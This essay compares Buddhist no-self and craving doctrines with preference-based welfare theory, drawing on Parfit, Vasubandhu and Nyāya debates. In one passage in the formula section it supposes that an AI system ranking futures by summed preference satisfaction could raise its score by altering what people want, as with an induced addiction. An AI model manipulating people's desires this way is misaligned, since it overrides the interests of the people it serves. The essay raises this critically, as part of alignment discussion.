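# The Buddhist no-self doctrine and the claim that individual preferences should decide what future is good

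## Preference sovereignty and the Buddhist ideas that challenge it

Preference sovereignty is the view that each person's wants settle what is good for that person. Economists, moral philosophers and some designers of artificial intelligence rely on versions of it when they ask which possible future would be best. Buddhism, which began with the teaching of Siddhārtha Gautama (the Buddha) in north India in about the fifth century BCE, contains two doctrines that are hard to reconcile with this view. One is that no enduring self exists to have those wants. The other is that craving, the grasping kind of desire, causes suffering, so satisfying it may not be as good as it seems. No classical Buddhist text discusses preference theory, so modern readers have to work out the conflict for themselves.

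### The welfare claim and the authority claim

The economist John Harsanyi stated preference sovereignty in 1977, writing that in deciding what is good or bad for somebody, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* treats this view as the end point of a change among welfare economists. A. C. Pigou and others of his generation thought welfare consisted in states of consciousness, and looked to people's desires only because they could measure desires in money. Their successors took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences itself.

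Preference sovereignty conflates two claims. The welfare claim is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The authority claim is that she has the last word on what is good for her. A slightly extended version of an example from Heathwood shows that the first can be true when the second is false. A guest longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries, but his host knows. Whether the slice is good for the guest overall may still depend entirely on his own desires, since these include desires not to be ill and to go hiking, and the pie would frustrate both. The host can see this and the guest can't, so the guest is wrong about his own good even if the welfare claim is true.

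Someone can also reject the welfare claim and still accept that people have the right to decide for themselves. A doctor may believe that quitting smoking would benefit her patient whether or not he wants to quit, and still hold that the decision is his. Having "the last word" can therefore mean being the best judge or having the right to decide. Evidence that people misjudge their own good counts directly against the idea that they are the best judges of it, but showing that somebody else may decide for them takes much more argument.

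Philosophers call the welfare claim desire theory. *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris 2014) discusses it alongside its two main rivals. Desire theory holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of desires, and a refinement, informed-desire theory, counts only what a person would want if she were rational and fully informed. A mental state theory holds that welfare consists solely in having certain experiences; in hedonism, the best-known version, these are pleasure and the absence of pain. An objective list theory holds that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Friendship can be good for a person on all three theories, but the first explains this by her wanting it, the second by her enjoying it, and the third by its being one of the things that make a life better.

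### A formula for the value of a future

The simplest way to get from desire theory to a ranking of futures is to add people up:

W(x) = Σ u_i(x)

Here x is a possible future, i indexes the individuals whose wants count, and u_i(x) measures how far person i gets what she wants in x. If Ana scores 8 and Ben 2 in one future, and Ana scores 6 and Ben 5 in another, the second has the higher total, 11 to 10. Adding the scores presupposes a common scale for comparing Ana's gains with Ben's, which is a difficulty unrelated to Buddhism.

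Each u_i is usually itself a sum. The version of desire theory that Heathwood calls summative adds the value of every satisfaction in a person's life and subtracts the disvalue of every frustration, with stronger desires counting for more. The alternative is to ask which whole life she would most like to lead. The two methods can give different answers because a person may prefer a life with fewer satisfactions in it. On standard forms of the theory, her desire is satisfied if the thing she wants happens, even if she feels nothing or never finds out.

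The no-self argument puts the index i in question. The formula treats each person as one unit, the same unit when she wants something and when she gets it, and it collects satisfactions under her name. If no lasting owner stands behind the name, somebody has to explain why the satisfactions should be collected in that way, and why the owner's verdict on them should carry special weight. The craving argument leaves i alone and turns to u. It asks whether a satisfied desire belongs on the plus side at all, when the desire is a craving that grows as one feeds it. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other. (The formula is of course modern, and matching each argument to one of its symbols is an inference from the Buddhist texts, not something found in them.)

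The choice of measure matters more if a machine is going to act on it. AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against what it calls a preferentist approach to alignment, which it describes as the dominant practice. One preferentist thesis, that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, is very close to W(x). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended a preference-based account of what AI should do, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would replace present wants with what humanity would want if it knew and understood more.

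A person who ranks futures by a slightly wrong measure can seldom do much damage, because rivals and the person's own limited abilities keep the world roughly as it was. A system able to bring about whichever future ranked highest would not have these limits. It could also raise W by changing what people want instead of changing the world. Heathwood repeats a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies it for life. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for a dose, and you get one. This raises the summative score, but Parfit thinks few people would accept the offer. An AI system might do the same on a large scale, though this is an inference from the formula.

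### Suffering, craving and the way out

The Buddha's first sermon, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* (translated on Access to Insight), outlines the Buddhist position in four noble truths. Suffering exists, it arises from craving, it ends when that craving ends, and the path to its end consists of right understanding, thought, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

The usual translation of duḥkha, "suffering", is too narrow. Harris explains that the most influential Buddhist scheme has three levels: ordinary pain, the trouble that attaches to pleasure because pleasure doesn't last, and the unsatisfactoriness of any experience that rests on unstable conditions. The Buddha's list in the sermon includes birth, ageing, sickness, death and not getting what one desires. A desire theorist could accept the last item, since on her theory frustrated desire is what makes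 a life go badly. But she would, other things being equal, remedy an unsatisfied desire by satisfying it, whereas the Buddha's remedy is to give up the craving. The sermon describes craving for sense pleasure, for existence and for non-existence.

Harris uses an apple to show how craving begins. The eye meets the apple and awareness of its colour arises, followed by a feeling tone (vedanā), in this case a pleasant one, and an impulse to reach out. These steps involve no mistake, and a fully awakened person also goes through them and enjoys the taste. Everyone else mistakes a stream of momentary seeings, touchings and tastings for one lasting apple that belongs to one lasting subject and can give lasting satisfaction. Craving (taṇhā in Pali, tṛṣṇā in Sanskrit) arises from this mistake and hardens into clinging, then into resentment when somebody else claims the apple. So although the two challenges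 to W(x) are logically separate, Buddhists connect them, holding that people crave as they do partly because they are wrong about who is craving.

The apple also shows why desire theory can't be dismissed simply on the ground that Buddhism teaches the extinction of all desire, an objection Heathwood lists in one line. Harris points out that the English word "desire" covers both grasping, which is craving, and the plain motivation to do something. The Buddha went on his daily round for alms without craving what he might receive. In *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, Framarin and Harris (2021) find the same distinction in the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that the Buddha acted from compassion, a motivation free of the false beliefs behind ordinary desire. Dharmakīrti considered whether to call compassion a "desire" a question about words. A preference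 theorist could appeal to such non-craving desires, which Buddhist texts often call chanda, though that word can also cover unwholesome desires.

Besides spoiling the present life, craving produces rebirth, according to the sermon, and each new life brings more ageing, sickness and death. Nirvana is the state in which ignorance and craving have ended for good, and suffering and rebirth end with them. An arhat is a person who has reached nirvana. A bodhisattva aims to become a buddha to free all other beings too, and Buddhists who take up this ideal put compassion at the centre of the path.

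Part of the Buddhist case against satisfying desires depends on rebirth. Harris notes that a Buddhist can call even poetry and raising children snares, because they bind us to the cycle of birth and death. Someone who expects to live only once has much less reason to agree, but the Buddhist description of craving from moment to moment does not depend on any later life.

### Persons and the two truths

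Buddhists analyze a person into five aggregates: material form, feeling, recognition, volitions and other mental factors, and consciousness. These are kinds of passing event, and Buddhists hold that together they account for everything in a person's experience, with no separate self that owns them. They also explain rebirth without a soul, as a causal series of events that continues from one life to the next. The Buddha declined to call the later person either the same as the earlier one or different.

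It is less certain that the Buddha himself flatly denied a self. *Theravāda Buddhist philosophy* (Davis, 2023) observes that in the early discourses the Buddha treats "there is a self" and "there is no self" as equally misguided, and regards things as non-self because they do not follow our wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* accepts that he never categorically ruled out a self beyond all experience, but adds that classical Indian philosophers, both Buddhists and their opponents, thought he had. The doctrine that threatens the index i therefore comes from these philosophers at least as much as from the Buddha.

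Buddhist philosophers reconciled the no-self doctrine with everyday speech by distinguishing two truths. Conventional truth is what is true in useful ordinary talk, and ultimate truth is what is true of reality as finally analysed. In the stock example, "chariot" is a convenient name for wheels, an axle and other parts in a certain arrangement, not for a further thing. *The Theory of Two Truths in India* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) reproduces a test from Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth century CE. If we smash a pot, the idea of a pot no longer applies to what is left. If we take away in thought the colour, shape and other properties of water, the idea of water no longer applies either. Whatever fails the test, as pots and water do, is only conventionally real.

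Persons fail it too, but talking about persons is still useful. For instance, a set of mental and physical events that identifies with its successors is less likely to smoke, because it treats the later illness as its own. On this account, the convention of persons is justified because it reduces suffering overall, but it does harm when people take it for more than a convention. Someone who wants to keep W(x) could therefore argue that the formula may only need to sum over conventional persons.

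The Buddha's early discourses do not draw this distinction explicitly. He was active in about 450 BCE, and his followers passed on the discourses by word of mouth for several centuries before writing them down. The distinction comes from the Abhidharma, the scholastic tradition that grew out of efforts to systematize his teaching, and whose views Vasubandhu surveyed. In the Abhidharma, only simple momentary events (dharmas) are ultimately real. The Madhyamaka school, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates from the first century CE onwards, went further. Its founder, Nāgārjuna, kept the two truths but denied that even momentary events have a nature of their own. The school calls this lack "emptiness". An Abhidharma philosopher who gives up persons can still treat events as the real bearers of suffering, but a Madhyamaka philosopher cannot, because in Madhyamaka events are no more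 ultimately real than persons.

### Four ways to respond

None of these schools supplies a replacement for W(x). Harris argues that Indian Buddhist texts contain no theory of welfare, meaning an account of what fundamentally makes a life go well. Framarin and Harris compare the Buddhist writers to doctors who agree that a patient's pain needs treating but never ask whether pain is bad in itself or bad because the patient wants it gone. On Harris's reading, the texts do exclude the simple desire theory, on which satisfying any desire improves a life, but suitably restricted versions of all three theories remain possible.

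Someone who takes the Buddhist arguments seriously can still use preferences as the measure, by arguing that conventional persons are real enough to have wants, including the want to be rid of a craving. She can extrapolate from people's preferences, counting what they would want if they understood themselves and the world better. She can instead judge a future by how much suffering and happiness it contains, regardless of who or what experiences them. Or she can value virtue and care, and prefer the future in which minds are wiser and more compassionate, even if most people would not have asked for it.

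## The argument that no self owns the preferences

How far the no-self doctrine threatens preference sovereignty depends on what Buddhists denied and how well they argued for it. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, says that Indian philosophers on both sides usually took a self to be the thing that the word "I" refers to, that has experiences and performs actions, and that lasts through time. Buddhists gave several arguments against such a self, and these do not all prove the same thing. None of the classical authors numbered their premises, so any numbered list of premises is a modern reconstruction.

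### Control, parts and evidence

The Buddha addressed the discourse on not-self, the Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta, to five monks in a deer park at Benares. In Ñanamoli Thera's translation, *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, he goes through the aggregates one at a time, starting with form (the body):

1. If form were self, it would not lead to affliction, and one could have it be as one wished.
2. Form does lead to affliction, and nobody can have it be as they wish.
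3. So form is not self.

He repeats this for feeling, perception, "determinations" (volitions and other mental factors) and consciousness, and then adds an argument from impermanence:

1. Each aggregate is impermanent.
2. What is impermanent is painful, since it is subject to change.
3. What is impermanent, painful and subject to change is not fit to be regarded as "mine", "I" or "my self".
4. So nobody should regard any of the aggregates in this way.

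The argument from control fits preferences rather well, although the Buddha does not apply it to them here. A smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette usually goes on wanting one. But the first premise is demanding. Reading Faithfully's *The Characteristic of Not-Self* translates it as "you could compel form", and it isn't obvious why a self must be something one can compel. Most people regard an arthritic hand as their own even though it won't move as they want. Neither argument shows that there is no self at all. The Buddha would also need the premise that a person contains nothing besides the five aggregates, which he does not state in this discourse.

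The *Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a king and the Buddhist monk Nāgasena, addresses this gap. Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reprints the passage in T. W. Rhys Davids's 1890 translation. Nāgasena tells the king his name and adds that it is only "a designation in common use", with no permanent individual behind it. The king asks who, in that case, receives the robes and food that people give to monks, who meditates, and who tells lies. He objects that killing Nāgasena would not be murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his nails, his brain or any of some thirty other parts of the body, and whether he is one of the aggregates, all of them combined, or something outside them. Nāgasena answers no every time. He then asks how the king travelled, learns that he came by chariot, and asks him the same questions about the axle, the wheels and the yoke.

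1. Nāgasena is not any one of his parts, or all of them combined, or anything apart from them.
2. A name that applies to none of these is only a convenient designation, which people use when the parts are present together.
3. So "Nāgasena" is only a convenient designation.

The argument is weakest at "all of them combined". Neither man explains why a chariot couldn't be a set of wheels, an axle and a yoke in working order. Hidalgo's *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare* attributes mereological nihilism, the view that composite things are unreal, to the later Abhidharma philosophers, and that doctrine would supply the missing reason. Someone who thinks that chariots are real can accept the comparison and conclude that persons are real too. Nāgasena also never returns to the king's list of murders and good deeds. He would presumably answer that a convenient designation is good enough for talking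 about them, and a defender of preferences might say the same about wants.

Vasubandhu's argument in the last chapter of his *Commentary on the Treasury of Abhidharma* does not depend on chariots. On Das's reconstruction, slightly simplified, it runs:

1. We have reason to accept something as real only if we can perceive it or validly infer it.
2. Perception and introspection reveal sensory qualities and mental events, but no self apart from these.
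3. Nothing that we observe requires such a self to explain it.
4. So we have no reason to accept a self apart from the aggregates.

Vasubandhu allows inferences to things nobody perceives. We can't see the faculty of sight, for example, but we can infer it from the fact that some people see and others are blind. He claims that no comparable difference requires a self to explain it. His own first premise seems to have been that whatever exists can be known. Das finds that questionable and replaces it with a weaker premise, a principle of economy. This makes the argument more plausible, but it now shows only that belief in a self is unsupported, not that there is no self. The argument then depends almost entirely on the third premise.

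### Parfit's reductionism

Derek Parfit used his own arguments to reach a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His reductionism holds that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and the occurrence of a series of interrelated physical and mental events. Parfit noticed the resemblance and included a short appendix of Buddhist passages.

Like Vasubandhu, Parfit treated the separate self as a hypothesis that lacks evidence. He imagined a Japanese woman who seems to remember life as a Celtic hunter in the Bronze Age, and whose memories archaeologists confirm. If there were many such cases, Parfit thought, we might have to believe that something non-physical carries memories from one life to another, but there is no good evidence of this sort. Vasubandhu believed in rebirth but saw no need for such a carrier, so the woman's memories would not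 have convinced him that one exists.

Parfit also asked what would happen if surgeons transplanted each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients woke up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet if only one operation had succeeded, most of us would say that he had survived, and his relation to each patient contains everything it would have contained in that case. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still having an intention, and there can be more or fewer of them. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can join two stages of a life that have no direct links.

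Parfit and Vasubandhu differ mainly on how real persons are. Parfit accepted that persons exist, much as nations do, but not as anything over and above their parts. Vasubandhu held that statements about persons can be true only conventionally.

### Wanting something again

The Nyāya school, a Hindu tradition of logic and debate, rejected Vasubandhu's third premise and cited desire as part of the evidence against it. The school's founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, lists desire, aversion, effort, pleasure, pain and knowledge as marks from which one can infer a self. Vātsyāyana wrote the earliest surviving commentary, which Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya translated in *Nyaya philosophy* (1967). He begins by describing a knower who becomes aware of an object, wants to get or avoid it, makes an effort, and gets or avoids it. In his description, the same individual knows, wants and acts.

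The inference from desire goes roughly as follows. A woman enjoys a mango, and a year later she sees another and wants it.

1. She wants the second mango because she remembers enjoying the first and recognises that this one is similar.
2. Nobody remembers an experience that somebody else had.
3. So whoever wants the mango now is the one who enjoyed the mango then.
4. In a series of momentary events, nothing is present on both occasions.
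5. So the desire belongs to a lasting self and not to a series of momentary events.

If this works, a defender of preference sovereignty doesn't need to prove separately that preferences have owners, because any preference someone has learned from experience would be evidence of an owner.

Vasubandhu replied by explaining memory without a rememberer. In Das's example, someone tastes a raspberry sorbet and registers that it is purple and crunchy. This leaves a memory trace that lasts only a moment but produces another like it, and so on down the stream of aggregates until, when conditions are right, one produces a conscious memory. Nothing lasts from the tasting to the remembering. A desire for more sorbet could presumably arise in the same way. Vasubandhu explained action similarly, as a sequence from recollection through interest, consideration and effort to the act. "So what does the self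 do here?" he asked, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* quotes. He also asked his opponents why, if a self directs the mind, thoughts arise in such disorder, and why the self can't concentrate for as long as it likes.

The Nyāya philosophers replied by asking who a memory belongs to if there is no self. Suppose Yajñadatta tells his friend Devadatta about blowing out the candles on his own fifth birthday, and years later Devadatta seems to remember blowing them out himself. A causal chain leads from the event to the apparent memory, and the two resemble each other, but Devadatta doesn't remember the event. It seems that a real memory has to belong to whoever had the original experience, and a lasting self would explain how it does.

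Vasubandhu first doubts that people own memories in the way they own cattle. A man called Caitra owns a cow in that he can use it for whatever he likes, and a memory is not much like that. But even if we do speak of owning mental states, Vasubandhu says that Caitra owns the cow only in the sense that the stream of events called "Caitra" causes changes in the stream called "the cow". Other people also affect the cow, so ownership must be a special sort of causal connection, but it is still only causation.

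Vasubandhu's theory needs a kind of connection that rules out Devadatta's birthday without assuming that the right memories are those that stay within one person. Parfit's treatment of the same problem may help. He imagined surgeons copying some of a man's memory traces of Venice into the brain of a woman, Jane, who then seems to remember a place she has never visited. Parfit called this a quasi-memory, an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience, whoever had the experience. Jane might also wake up longing to go back. If that is possible, premise 2 is true only because of how we use the word "remember", and the wanting does not require one lasting subject.

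The Nyāya argument shows that something has to connect a present want with a past enjoyment, and that not just any causal chain will do, but it doesn't show that the connection must be a substance. Vasubandhu's theory is simpler, but it still lacks an explanation of what makes a stream one stream.

### Buddhists who kept the person, and those who kept silent

The Vātsīputrīyas, a Buddhist school known to historians as Personalists or Pudgalavādins, accepted the aggregates and rejected an eternal soul, but held that there is also a person, neither the same as the aggregates nor entirely different from them. According to Goodman, in *Vasubandhu*, they posited this person to explain personal unity and identity. Cummiskey (2020), in *Ego-less Agency*, repeats an estimate, which he calls contested, that they may have made up a quarter of the Buddhist monks in India in the seventh century.

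Vasubandhu asked the Personalists what it means for the person to "depend upon" the aggregates. They might mean that "person" is a concept people apply to the aggregates, as they apply "milk" to a certain colour, taste and smell. In that case the word refers only to aggregates, and the Personalists agree with him. Or they might mean that the aggregates cause the person. Since the aggregates change all the time, a person they cause must change too, and so can't be what stays the same.

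This argument is less decisive than it looks. Das compares the Personalists' person to an emergent entity, which has powers that the aggregates alone do not explain and might persist through change. Vasubandhu rules this out with a separate doctrine, that nothing can change. He argues that if a thing became different it would differ from itself, which is absurd, so what looks like change must be one thing replacing another. Anyone who thinks a green banana is still the same banana once it ripens will reject this, and can keep something like the Personalists' person. That person would own preferences, though it would not be eternal.

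Other readers of the early discourses think the Buddha was never arguing about whether a self exists. They take "not-self" to be a practice of disowning things one would otherwise cling to, a view the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu has defended at length. A passage in *Readings on Self & Not-self* supports them, because in it the Buddha tells a monk that he has left several questions undeclared, including whether the soul is the same as the body, as they are "not connected with the goal". The discourse at Benares also fits this reading, since the Buddha tells the five monks to regard each aggregate as "not mine", and their minds are free of clinging by the end.

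On this interpretation, the doctrine is a much milder challenge to the claim that preferences should decide what future is good. If a woman notices her longing for a promotion and thinks "this is not mine," the longing may influence her less, but she has learned nothing about whether wants have owners. The practice is still more than a technique, because the Buddha says that a person who regards the aggregates in this way understands them as they really are. Vasubandhu went much further, holding that nobody who believes in an independent self can be liberated. The argument that preferences have no owner therefore has to draw on Vasubandhu or a similar thinker, because the Benares discourse alone isn't enough to support it.

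### What owning a preference amounts to

No Buddhist text draws out what Vasubandhu's view means for preferences, but his remarks about the cow suggest an answer. If he is right, Ana's wish to live by the sea is hers because it arises within the stream of events called "Ana" and has the right causal connections with the rest of that stream. We can still count its satisfaction under her name in W(x), the sum of everyone's satisfactions. We lose only the deeper explanation that the wish and its fulfilment both belong to one lasting subject who benefits.

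The no-self doctrine weakens the authority claim more. People often defend that claim by saying that Ana's preferences are hers and so hers to judge, as if she owned them like a house. Vasubandhu's doubt about owning mental states applies here, since Ana can't dispose of her wishes as she could a house. Cummiskey accepts the inference "no self; thus no autonomous self", at least if autonomy requires, as Immanuel Kant's followers hold, a self that stands over its desires and governs them. He still thinks that people are agents in a robust sense, because they can respond to reasons, and that meditation and insight can make them better at it. Ana's authority could rest on this ability instead, but people have it in different degrees, which is a problem for anyone who wants everyone's say to count equally.

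The lack of an owner also doesn't give anyone else authority over Ana's wishes. An official who says that no self owns them has no self either, and so has no better claim to them. Buddhists have usually drawn a different moral conclusion. Śāntideva, for example, argued that because suffering has no owner, it should be relieved wherever it occurs.

### Why a later stage should obey an earlier one

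In a hypothetical future where people live for centuries, Mira signs a contract at 30 stating that she will always be a composer, that nobody may alter her memory or character, and that her trustees must refuse any later request to change these terms. At 300 she finds music tedious and wants to give her money away and start again. Should the wishes she had at 30 count, or the ones she has now?

Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity shows how far apart the two Miras could be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she keeps 80 per cent of her direct psychological links over each decade, and that the losses compound. After n decades the share that remains is

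C(n) = 0.8ⁿ

At 40 she still has 80 per cent of the links she had at 30. At 80 she has 33 per cent, at 130 about 11 per cent, and at 300 about 0.24 per cent. Each decade is closely tied to the next, so continuity never breaks, but almost nothing connects the woman who signed to the woman the trustees are refusing.

If Mira has an enduring self, the 300-year-old woman is the same person who signed. That gives the trustees only limited support, because someone can normally release herself from a promise she made to herself. If Mira is a stream of events, her young self looks more like a stranger who decided how somebody else must live. Parfit made a similar point about imprudence. He thought that a boy who starts smoking, knowing he may suffer for it decades later, does something morally wrong, just as he would if he imposed that risk on another person.

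Parfit also described a case in which a weak connection between two stages of a life makes the earlier wish harder, rather than easier, to cancel. A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that makes the gift automatic and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as no longer him. When the middle-aged landowner does ask, she may well feel that he can't release her from a promise she made to someone else. Mira's case seems to differ because her wish is about how the later woman should spend her own days, whereas the nobleman's is about land and peasants.

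Vasubandhu also asked how a monk's vow not to kill or steal can have effects long after he has taken it. Other Abhidharma philosophers thought that the vow must create an invisible physical entity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vasubandhu answered that it changes the monk's dispositions, so that he thinks of the vow when he is about to act. If we extend this answer to Mira, her decision at 30 binds her for as long as it keeps shaping her character. After that, a contract might force her to comply, but she would no longer be keeping a vow in Vasubandhu's sense.

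Mira at 30 can accept this argument and still provide for the woman she will become. Vasubandhu traced ordinary prudence, such as saving money for one's old age, to "self-love" that mistakes the aggregates for a lasting self. But he also thought that bodhisattvas, who have trained themselves out of this mistake, care more about others as a result. Someone with their outlook would still put money aside for a woman of 300, because she will be hungry without it. Her hunger is a reason to provide for her, but not to choose her profession.

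### Desires that need a self to come true

Some preferences are about the self. People want to live for ever, to be remembered for what they really are, or to become a better person. Hidalgo argues that if there is no self, nothing can satisfy desires of this kind. He is defending the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good, and has to deal with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in whatever experiences they liked. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want actually to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and a body floating in a tank does and is nothing much. Hidalgo's answer comes to this:

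1. The desires to be a real agent and to be a certain sort of person are desires about an enduring "I" that acts and has qualities.
2. There is no such "I".
3. So these desires go unsatisfied outside the machine as well as inside it.
4. A desire that fares equally badly either way gives no reason to stay out.

He compares someone who wants the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. They won't, wherever that person chooses to live.

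If Hidalgo is right, the desires he describes do not affect which future W(x) ranks highest, because a desire that goes unsatisfied in every possible future takes the same amount off a person's score in all of them. He also makes the stronger claim that a theory of welfare should ignore desires that depend on false beliefs. This covers many more cases, since some of those desires can still be satisfied. For example, a man who wants to visit Lisbon only because he wrongly believes that his grandmother was born there can still go.

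One could reply that persons exist conventionally, so someone can conventionally be kind or brave. Hidalgo answers that, as he understands conventional truth, calling ourselves persons is a useful fiction. Nozick's point was that we want to actually be agents, not just think of ourselves as agents, which we could also do inside the experience machine.

This answer depends on a particular theory of conventional truth, and Das finds a different one in Vasubandhu. On Das's reading, a word refers to whatever normally causes competent speakers to use it, even if their beliefs about it are badly mistaken. "I" therefore refers to a stream of aggregates, although nearly everyone who uses the word imagines a lasting self. Vasubandhu insists that people who say "the pot exists" speak truly. If so, the desire "that I be kind" is about a stream of aggregates, and a stream can be kind in the sense that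 it reliably produces kind acts. Similarly, a medieval villager who wants to watch the sun rise can satisfy that desire even though she wrongly believes that the sun travels round the Earth.

So Hidalgo's first premise is too broad. Wanting a mango doesn't require an enduring self, and on Das's reading of Vasubandhu, neither does wanting to be kind. The comparison with the triangle fits a narrower group of desires, in which a lasting subject is part of what the person wants. Someone may want the very subject who is now awake to exist in a thousand years, and may refuse in advance to accept any series of successors instead, however closely they resembled her and whatever caused them. If Vasubandhu is right, no future contains what she wants. Many people who say they want to live forever have probably never considered whether they mean this or would accept such a series. Telling them about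 the doctrine may not settle the question, since Shaun Nichols and colleagues found an unusually strong fear of death among Tibetan monastics who deny that there is a lasting self.

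## The argument that satisfying craving is not a good

The other Buddhist argument does not depend on what Vasubandhu wrote about the self. Even if Ana is one lasting person and her wants are fully her own, Buddhists would doubt that her life goes better whenever she gets what she wants, because they think most of her wanting is craving.

### From contact to clinging

In the example of the apple, seeing the fruit led to a pleasant feeling tone, and then to craving and clinging. Buddhists call the first link in this chain "contact", meaning the meeting of a sense organ, an object and awareness of the object. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, a discourse from the Pali canon, the Buddha says that clinging leads in turn to a new birth, and then to more ageing, death and despair.

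For an awakened person, the chain stops at feeling tone. He still enjoys the apple and, as Harris explains, still calls it an apple. Anyone can similarly call a group of trees a forest without believing that the forest is something more than the trees. He also still feels pain, and the early texts describe the Buddha falling ill and getting a splinter in his toe. They are less clear about mental pain. The *Questions of King Milinda* denies that an arhat feels any, but in one discourse the Buddha hesitates to teach because teaching foolish people would be wearying.

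Buddhists don't object to pleasure as such. Framarin and Harris quote a discourse in which the Buddha claims that he can sit silent and motionless for seven days and nights, in greater pleasure than the king of Magadha enjoys. For them, the problem begins with the craving that follows pleasure, and a desire theorist counts getting what one craves as a benefit.

### Three kinds of suffering

Explicit suffering (duḥkha-duḥkhatā) is whatever feels bad, such as a stubbed toe. The suffering of change (vipariṇāma-duḥkhatā) applies to pleasant experiences. For example, a man enjoys every day of a two-week holiday by the sea but is wretched on the last evening because he doesn't want it to end. In his commentary, Vasubandhu calls a pleasant feeling agreeable when it arises and while it lasts, but suffering when it changes. Conditioned suffering (saṃskāra-duḥkhatā) affects everything an unawakened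 person experiences, including what feels neither good nor bad. Harris compares it to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you.

It isn't obvious why a dull, painless afternoon should count as suffering. The Tibetan commentator Tsong-kha-pa answered that countless sufferings are always about to arise, however calm things seem. Asaṅga, a philosopher of the fourth century CE, said that the habits behind anger and craving are still present and may flare up at any time. But both describe a risk, and someone can be at risk all her life without being harmed.

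A desire theorist can describe all three kinds as frustrated desires. The man with the stubbed toe wants the pain to stop, the holidaymaker wants another week, and the employee wants a secure job. The classification suggests only that people have more frustrated desires than they notice, which does not refute her theory. To refute it, a Buddhist has to find something wrong with the desires that people do satisfy.

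### Objects that fail and cravings that grow

Harris finds two critiques of pleasure in the early texts. The one he calls object-related is that the things people enjoy are hard to get, hard to keep and certain to decay. The subject-related critique is that the craving mind is itself at fault, whatever the world is like.

The story of Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, illustrates the object-related critique. In *Bhaddiya Kāḷigodha*, other monks hear him say "What bliss!" under a tree and assume he is missing his throne. He explains to the Buddha that as king he was afraid even with guards inside and outside his apartments, his city and his countryside. Now he owns nothing that anyone would want to take, and he is at ease.

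Aśvaghoṣa, a poet of the second century CE, has the young Buddha-to-be make a similar argument in the verse biography *The Buddha-carita of Aśvaghoṣa*. A crowd of women tries to charm the prince in a garden, and his friend Udāyin tells him that it is rude to ignore them and that many famous sages have given in. The prince replies that he doesn't despise the objects of the senses but can't enjoy them because he keeps thinking of how they will end.

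The subject-related critique is harsher. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the wanderer Māgaṇḍiya has called the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. The Buddha asks him to imagine a leper who scratches off his scabs and burns his sores over a pit of embers. The burning makes the sores fouler, but he gets a little enjoyment from it because it relieves the itch. After a doctor cures him, he would struggle to get away if two strong men dragged him to the same pit. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that the fire was just as hot before, and that the leper found it pleasant only because the disease had damaged his senses. The Buddha says the same is true of sensual pleasures, and that the more people indulge in them, the more they crave. Harris also cites another discourse's image of a starving dog gnawing a bone that has blood on it but no meat.

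These images support three complaints that need to be assessed separately: that satisfying a craving makes it grow, that the pleasure is really a kind of pain, and that the person never gets what she craves.

How much damage growth does depends on how fast it is. Suppose a craving starts at strength 1, each satisfaction multiplies its strength by g, and after n satisfactions the person is frustrated once. A summative desire theorist, who adds up satisfactions and subtracts frustrations according to their strength, would give this part of her life the score

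S = (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) − gⁿ

If the craving doubles each time (g = 2), S is always −1, so a single frustration outweighs all the satisfactions before it. If the craving grows by 10 per cent each time, ten satisfactions add about 15.9 and the frustration subtracts 2.6, so S is about 13.3. Growth in craving is therefore bad by the desire theorist's own standard when it is fast or when frustrations are common. If the supply never fails, faster growth gives a higher score, which is why Parfit's example of the lifelong addict is a problem for the summative theory. The sum is only an illustration, and no Buddhist text contains one like it.

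The claim that the pleasure is really pain is harder to accept. The leper can be wrong about what the fire is doing to his skin, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong about whether it feels good at the time. Harris thinks it misreads the image to treat the pleasure as good in itself but outweighed by the infection. He thinks the pleasure is itself a kind of suffering, because it contains a subtle dissatisfaction that people don't notice. This is possible, since people often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. But the Buddha grants that the leper gets "a modicum of enjoyment", which suggests that the pleasure is real, though small. The cured man's struggle to keep away from the fire doesn't settle the matter either, because he no longer has the itch that the fire relieved.

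Harris explains the bare bone through the mistake behind craving. People crave lasting satisfaction from lasting things, and no such things exist. In everyday terms, the prince is right that beauty lasts for years, and disappointment comes when it fades. In ultimate truth, only momentary events exist, so a person who craves something lasting fails to get it at every moment, even while she is enjoying herself. Harris concludes that the suffering of change is "nested", with faint dissatisfaction throughout the pleasure and obvious pain when it stops.

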